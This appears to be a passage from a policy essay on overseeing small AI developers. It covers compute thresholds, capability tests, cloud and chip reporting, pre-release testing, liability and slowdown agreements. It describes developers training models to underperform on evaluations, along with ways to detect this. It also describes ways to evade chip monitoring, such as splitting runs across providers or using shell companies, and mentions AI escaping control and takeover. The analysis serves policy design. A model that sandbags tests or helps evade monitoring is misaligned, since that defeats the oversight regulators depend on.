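The size of the largest runs gives another rough check on the projected trend. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. If compute had since grown 4.6-fold a year, the largest run would now be above 1.6 × 10^27. Vladimir Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5 is about a fifth of that. This is only a guess about one company, but it suggests that at least one leading developer is behind the trend.

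These forecasts also count models, while Sacks was worried about companies. A large developer can release several covered models a year and test them all with the same staff and procedures. The lower threshold will therefore be much less of a burden than one would expect from the number of models if most of the 103 to 306 come from a dozen firms, though Sacks will have been largely right if they come from a hundred start-ups.

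### Fixed, rising and falling thresholds

Whatever number a legislature chooses, it also has to decide whether the number should change. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and some dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The time until a developer can build that capability without crossing the threshold is:

years = log(compute needed today / threshold today) / log(yearly efficiency gain × yearly growth of the threshold)

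The table uses the sixfold yearly efficiency gain from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and a constant price of $2 per chip-hour. The rising threshold grows 4.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's projection for the largest training runs.

| Threshold | Level after two years | Cost of a run at that level | Time until the capability falls below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the largest runs | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $237 million | 8 months |
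| Stays fixed | 10^25 FLOP | $11 million | 15 months |
| Falls with compute needs | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | $310,000 | Never |

A rising threshold keeps the rules focused on a few leaders. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But models with a given dangerous capability would fall below a rising threshold sooner than a fixed one, because the threshold goes up while the compute needed to reach that capability comes down.

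A falling threshold would continue to cover every model with the capability, but within two years it would also cover anyone who could spend a few hundred thousand dollars on a training run. Most of those developers would be building harmless models. A fixed threshold has two milder problems. It covers more firms each year as budgets grow, and after 15 months it no longer covers every model with the capability.

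A compute threshold that rises over time is enough if the main danger is a new capability and large developers always reach new capabilities first. If the main danger is small teams gaining capabilities that large developers already have, the threshold has to stay fixed or fall, and even then it misses teams that fine-tune someone else's model. A legislature worried about both could put light duties, such as registration, at a low fixed threshold and reserve audits for developers near the frontier.

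American legislators have left little room for such adjustments. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the review must consider, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

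No available test does well on all of these criteria. A developer can plan its training compute, but outsiders misjudged the compute used for Claude for most of the year. Revenue is simple and usually known in advance, though a private company may not publish it. Capability is closest to what regulators care about, but nobody knows it for certain until the model exists.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can build. California's legislators raised the revenue test in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was just above $100 million, and the company later released GLM-5.3. Even under the original test, the law would have applied to Z.ai only if it also had a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

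A law can reduce these gaps by using several measures of size. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six, including more than $1 billion raised for AI and more than 500 AI employees. The other four are valuation, revenue, research spending and compute. The initiative has a separate capability requirement. Mirendil has raised enough to exceed the funding figure, though it might stay below a revenue test for years. But a team that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 on rented chips could be small by all six measures.

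## Oversight that does not depend on a developer's size

A rule that covers a team like that has to be based on something other than size, such as what the team's model can do, whose chips the team rents or what harm the model causes. Each approach covers some of the ways a small team could get a dangerous model and misses others.

### Duties that begin when a model shows an ability

Under a capability trigger, a developer's duties begin when tests show that its model has a specified capability. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes such a trigger for automated AI research. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running models for customers.

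A similar trigger for hacking or biology would cover a small team's model whether the team pretrained, fine-tuned or distilled it. It could also cover a specialized model like Evo 2.

Simple tests are cheap. At AISI's price of about $46 for a long run with GLM-5.2, ten attempts at the simulated network attack would cost less than $500. Thorough tests cost far more. The research showing that AI could turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks cost over $100,000. A trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory also requires recruiting participants and giving them access to a laboratory.

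A developer might also train its model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that evaluators could detect this by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. These checks require access to the company, so the government has to know it exists.

If an unnoticed team publishes its model's weights, government evaluators can download and test them without the team's help. If the team sells access, evaluators can buy it and test the model that way. If the team keeps the model to itself, only the team can run the tests, and it may choose not to because it would rather not know the results.

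A legislature could require testing before release instead of waiting for someone to discover that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, anyone who trained GLM-5.3 further might have to run a standard hacking test before publishing the new version. The test would cost a careful team a few hundred dollars, but the requirement would not stop a malicious team. Hobbyists would have good reason to object if the rule covered every harmless modification.

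In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They might notice an ability that the developer had not looked for. But each company needs its own evaluators, who could make up a large share of the people in a ten-person firm's office. The arrangement is practical for five large developers but much less so for hundreds of start-ups.

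### Watching chips and cloud customers

A cloud provider can check who its customers are, much as a bank does, and report unusually large jobs. It knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, without looking at the customer's code. These reports could alert a regulator to a developer before the developer has a model to test.

The United States adopted a narrow version of this in November 2026. Until then, under a position the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took in 2009, US export controls generally did not cover renting out computing power (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could therefore use the same chip in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to prevent this.

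According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100's is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

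The rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not the customer's total computation, so a customer just below the threshold can complete a large run by taking longer. The table assumes 50% utilization.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10^19 | Half a minute |
| Magic's cheaper model | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5 days |
| Magic's larger model | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7 weeks |
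| Kimi K2.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 months |
| A run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 10 months |
| A run at the American states' threshold | 10^26 | 8.4 years |

At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so a small team can do a great deal without reaching the limit. A team in the United States, India or France isn't subject to it. The rule makes more sense as a restriction on large Chinese developers, which need far more than 760 chips to serve their users and run experiments.

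A general reporting system could use a lower threshold. To notice a run of 10^24 FLOP stretched over a year, a regulator would need reports on every customer with 64 H100s, about as much hardware as Surge AI used for one fine-tuning experiment. Counting total chip-hours would work better, because a team couldn't avoid detection by training slowly. A run of that size takes about 560,000 H100-hours. But many harmless businesses use that much, and fine-tuning would still go unnoticed.

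Cloud providers would have to pay for these checks, and some customers would object to the loss of privacy. The November rule has already drawn criticism for how the government wrote it. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

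A team that buys its own chips avoids cloud checks, so a government might also want to track chip sales. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a sales register would have an obvious place to start. Larkspur's 25,000 chips would be easy to spot in it, but a purchase of 64 probably wouldn't stand out.

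### Training spread over many sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one place with very fast connections. Some newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, each taking two bytes. Each exchange of updates between sites transfers 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle 94% of the time. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, the delay adds only about 3% to the training time. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three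 continents, though that model is small by current standards.

A team could rent 500 H100s from each of five providers and perform 10^25 FLOP in about three months, with no provider supplying more than 760. The November rule addresses part of this problem by adding together "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster explains are those that share resources and operate as a unified whole. It is less clear whether that includes unrelated providers whose chips a customer connects itself. Even if it does, each provider would have to find out about the others.

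A central register could match customers across cloud providers, but only if it recorded their real identities. A team willing to set up five shell companies could still evade it. Distributed training therefore makes cloud reporting much less useful for finding developers who are trying to hide, though it remains fairly useful for finding others.

### Testing before release and limits on distillation

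Most small teams depend on a model built by a larger, well-funded developer, so a government could require that developer to do the safety testing rather than thousands of small teams. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to train the model the way a malicious user might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and withhold the weights if the result was too dangerous.

This would be a new kind of rule for the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). That control didn't restrict open release, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

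A duty to test before release wouldn't cover a team that pretrains its own model and keeps it private. It would also need China's cooperation, because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks.

The case for open release is strong, and delaying a release also delays its benefits. Muennighoff and colleagues could build s1 because Alibaba had published Qwen. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and no provider can suddenly cut off its access. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

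A testing duty would be easier to defend if it covered only models that were clearly more capable than any already available to download. That would exempt most releases, which matters because a university group can't spend a million dollars to imitate an attacker. The comparison would need to be with the models available on a fixed date, because otherwise a series of small improvements could all avoid testing.

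Distillation from closed models needs a different control. Providers can verify customers and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. These checks might slow a developer that wants millions of exchanges, but they would probably miss a project as small as s1, and they do not prevent distillation from open-weight models.

Small developers can reasonably object that such controls would let large companies decide who may compete with them. A government that required customer checks could reduce this problem by limiting the grounds on which a provider may refuse service.

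### Incident reports, liability and whistleblowers

Most incident-reporting duties in the state laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. A broader law could require reports from cloud providers, websites that host models, and victims. In the attack on print-management software that Ezra and Zhang described, 395 organizations could have filed reports without knowing who built the model the attacker used. Reports would come too late for the first victims, and some victims wouldn't realize that the attacker had used AI, but the reports would still help defenders warn others.

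Liability also applies to developers of any size. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation, but he thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, arguing that a company's incentives don't match the public's.

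The mismatch is worst for small teams, since a company can't pay more than it has:

expected liability = chance of the accident × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but a start-up with $2 million in assets expects to lose only $20,000. It has little financial reason to spend $1 million on safety, even though the public would gain much more than that. *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. That makes lawsuits easier to win but doesn't give the start-up any more money. Compulsory insurance would help more, because the insurer would have to cover the damage and would want to inspect the company first, but a team working in secret wouldn't buy it.

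The United Nations brief recommends protecting employees who report on their employers, since companies' own reports are no substitute for outside checks. This protection takes few resources, and employees can reveal a model that no evaluator knows about. But it works less well when fewer people know about a project. If each person who knows about a dangerous project has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 99% with 100 people and 40% with ten. With one researcher and a set of AI agents, it is 5%. The more research staff AI replaces, the less governments can rely on whistleblowers, unless the agents report dangerous work.

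### Defenses that work whoever built the model

Some protections don't require anyone to find the developer. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening can work whether an attacker used Evo 2, a fine-tuned chatbot or no AI at all, as long as the attacker has to buy the DNA. It can fail if some suppliers don't screen, if the attacker splits the order between several suppliers, or if an AI system designs a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any known one. Suppliers pay for the screening, and legitimate researchers sometimes face delays.

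In cybersecurity, a software company can send out a fix before publishing the code that reveals the flaw, which would close the gap that Lee exploited in Firefox. Schools and small hospitals also need someone to install the fix. Many can't afford this, so governments would probably have to pay. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that defenders may still be struggling with Mythos when an open-weight equivalent appears, and gives this as a reason to slow frontier development.

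Public-health preparations, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and stockpiling masks, also protect people against natural outbreaks, so they are worth funding even if no small team ever builds a dangerous biological model. But they do little against an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

### The December debate about slowdown agreements

Several researchers want governments to use the time before dangerous AI arrives, or to gain more time, by agreeing to slow development. One such proposal, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", would make all AI research public so that countries could see what others were doing. According to backslashN, "Plan A" treats publishing better methods as safe because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously.

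Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP challenges that assumption. On December 5, backslashN suggested that unmonitored chips might become dangerous very soon, or might already be dangerous. The commenter 2001zhaozhao concluded more narrowly that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause therefore can't last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that matching the original Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the better methods developed since, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. The next table starts from his 10^26 figure and estimates when a secret project could match Fable 5 with a year-long run. One column assumes that efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, as it has in recent years, and the other assumes that the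 agreement slows this to twofold.

| Hidden H100s | Cost at $40,000 each | FLOP in a year | Wait at 6x a year | Wait at 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 years | 6 years |
| 760 | $30 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 5,000 | $200 million | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2 months | 4 months |

A government that hides 5,000 chips could therefore get around the agreement almost immediately. A small team would find it harder to hide that many, and with a few hundred it would have to wait more than a year before starting. That makes backslashN's concern more urgent for secret government projects than for small teams, unless the dangerous capability needs much less compute than Fable 5 did.

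The agreement could extend monitoring to smaller groups of chips each year. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the permitted amount of compute as algorithms improve. The agency would then have to watch a growing number of ordinary businesses, just as domestic regulators would under a falling threshold.

It could also try to slow the improvement in methods, but this may be difficult because the original research can take very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that inventing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than a day. Finding out whether an idea still works in a large model takes more compute, as Magic discovered.

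*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a more encouraging model, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If that is right, limiting large developers' chips would also slow the supply of new methods to small teams. The result may not hold if AI systems learn to find better methods without more compute.

Very fast progress could also follow if an agreement fails. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that this happens if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and development can then catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Publishing every new method, as under Plan A, makes it easier for whoever breaks the agreement to catch up.

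### A slowdown for frontier companies only

A government could start sooner by slowing only the frontier companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers the most concrete plan. Each company would log everything that runs on its chips, classify the work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. The company would then move most of its compute from improving its models to serving customers and doing safety research.

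In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve its models. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

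Small teams weaken the plan partly because a frontier company could pay them to do the restricted work. Outside compute is among the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most, and they want companies to state explicitly that they aren't using it for restricted work. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies also agree not to buy AI-generated data. Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game, and would combine them with safety standards and direct limits on how fast models improve.

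The plan also leaves out a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier companies used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Most of the rest was in use for other purposes and belonged to many owners, so a small team would still have to raise the money to rent it.

If the leading developers slowed down, followers would too, because they learn from the leaders. The essay *America First* argues that slowing American developers would probably slow open-weight models elsewhere, since the developers of models such as Kimi K3 borrow from American models. The AI Futures Project puts China's lag at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. It acknowledges that domestic limits don't control what trailing developers do.

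Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow AI development without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If a rival got too close, American companies could move their chips back to research. They could respond the same way to a small team trying to take the lead, if someone noticed the team in time. That response wouldn't help if the team only needed to reach a fixed level of capability to be dangerous.
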